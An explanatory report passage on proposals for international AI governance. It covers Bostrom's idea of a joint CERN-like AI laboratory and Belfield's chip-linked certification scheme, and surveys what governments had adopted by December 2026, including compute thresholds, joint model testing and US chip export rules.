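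Security would be harder than at CERN, whose treaty requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory might need to keep its weights and methods secret while employing people from many countries, some with diplomatic protections. Bostrom considers this a serious disadvantage. Limiting membership to allies would reduce the risk of spying but give excluded countries more reason to start a rival project.

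Countries outside a joint AI laboratory could start a rival project, as the Soviet Union and its allies did when they created Intersputnik to compete with Intelsat. A joint laboratory would end the AI race only if its members also banned competing projects at home and other capable countries joined or stopped. Bostrom doubts that governments are willing to take these steps. But he accepts that rival powers might find a joint laboratory fairer than a national project, and that some might give up their own AI efforts for it more readily than for an American company.

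### What governments had adopted by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body certified countries' oversight of AI, and no treaty made access to chips depend on that oversight. The EU and several American states had adopted compute thresholds for frontier models, which is a start on the first institution Belfield proposes, but none of them required developers to get approval before a training run.

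Governments have begun testing AI models together. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and others agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, and in July 2026 British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3. But the network has no right to inspect data centres, and Anthropic was free to decline British testing of its latest model. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, which can assess evidence about risks but has no power to inspect developers.

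US chip policy has moved away from Belfield's agreement. In November 2026, the United States repealed the diffusion rule, the agreement's closest equivalent, without ever enforcing it. The replacement rule depends more on where a buyer has its headquarters and whether the buyer might pass the chips on.

There was no joint frontier laboratory either. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned AI gigafactories to CERN in February 2025, but these were meant to provide computing power to many companies and researchers. Bostrom's model was closest to existing practice, because foreigners could already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public. However, the US government had not publicly promised to give up its powers to take over such companies.

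The United States could introduce a limited form of certification without a treaty. It already attaches conditions to licences for advanced chips, and could also require the buyer's country to test frontier models and protect their weights. Other countries would have good reason to comply, but the United States would write the standard and could change it, and nobody would check whether American developers met it too.
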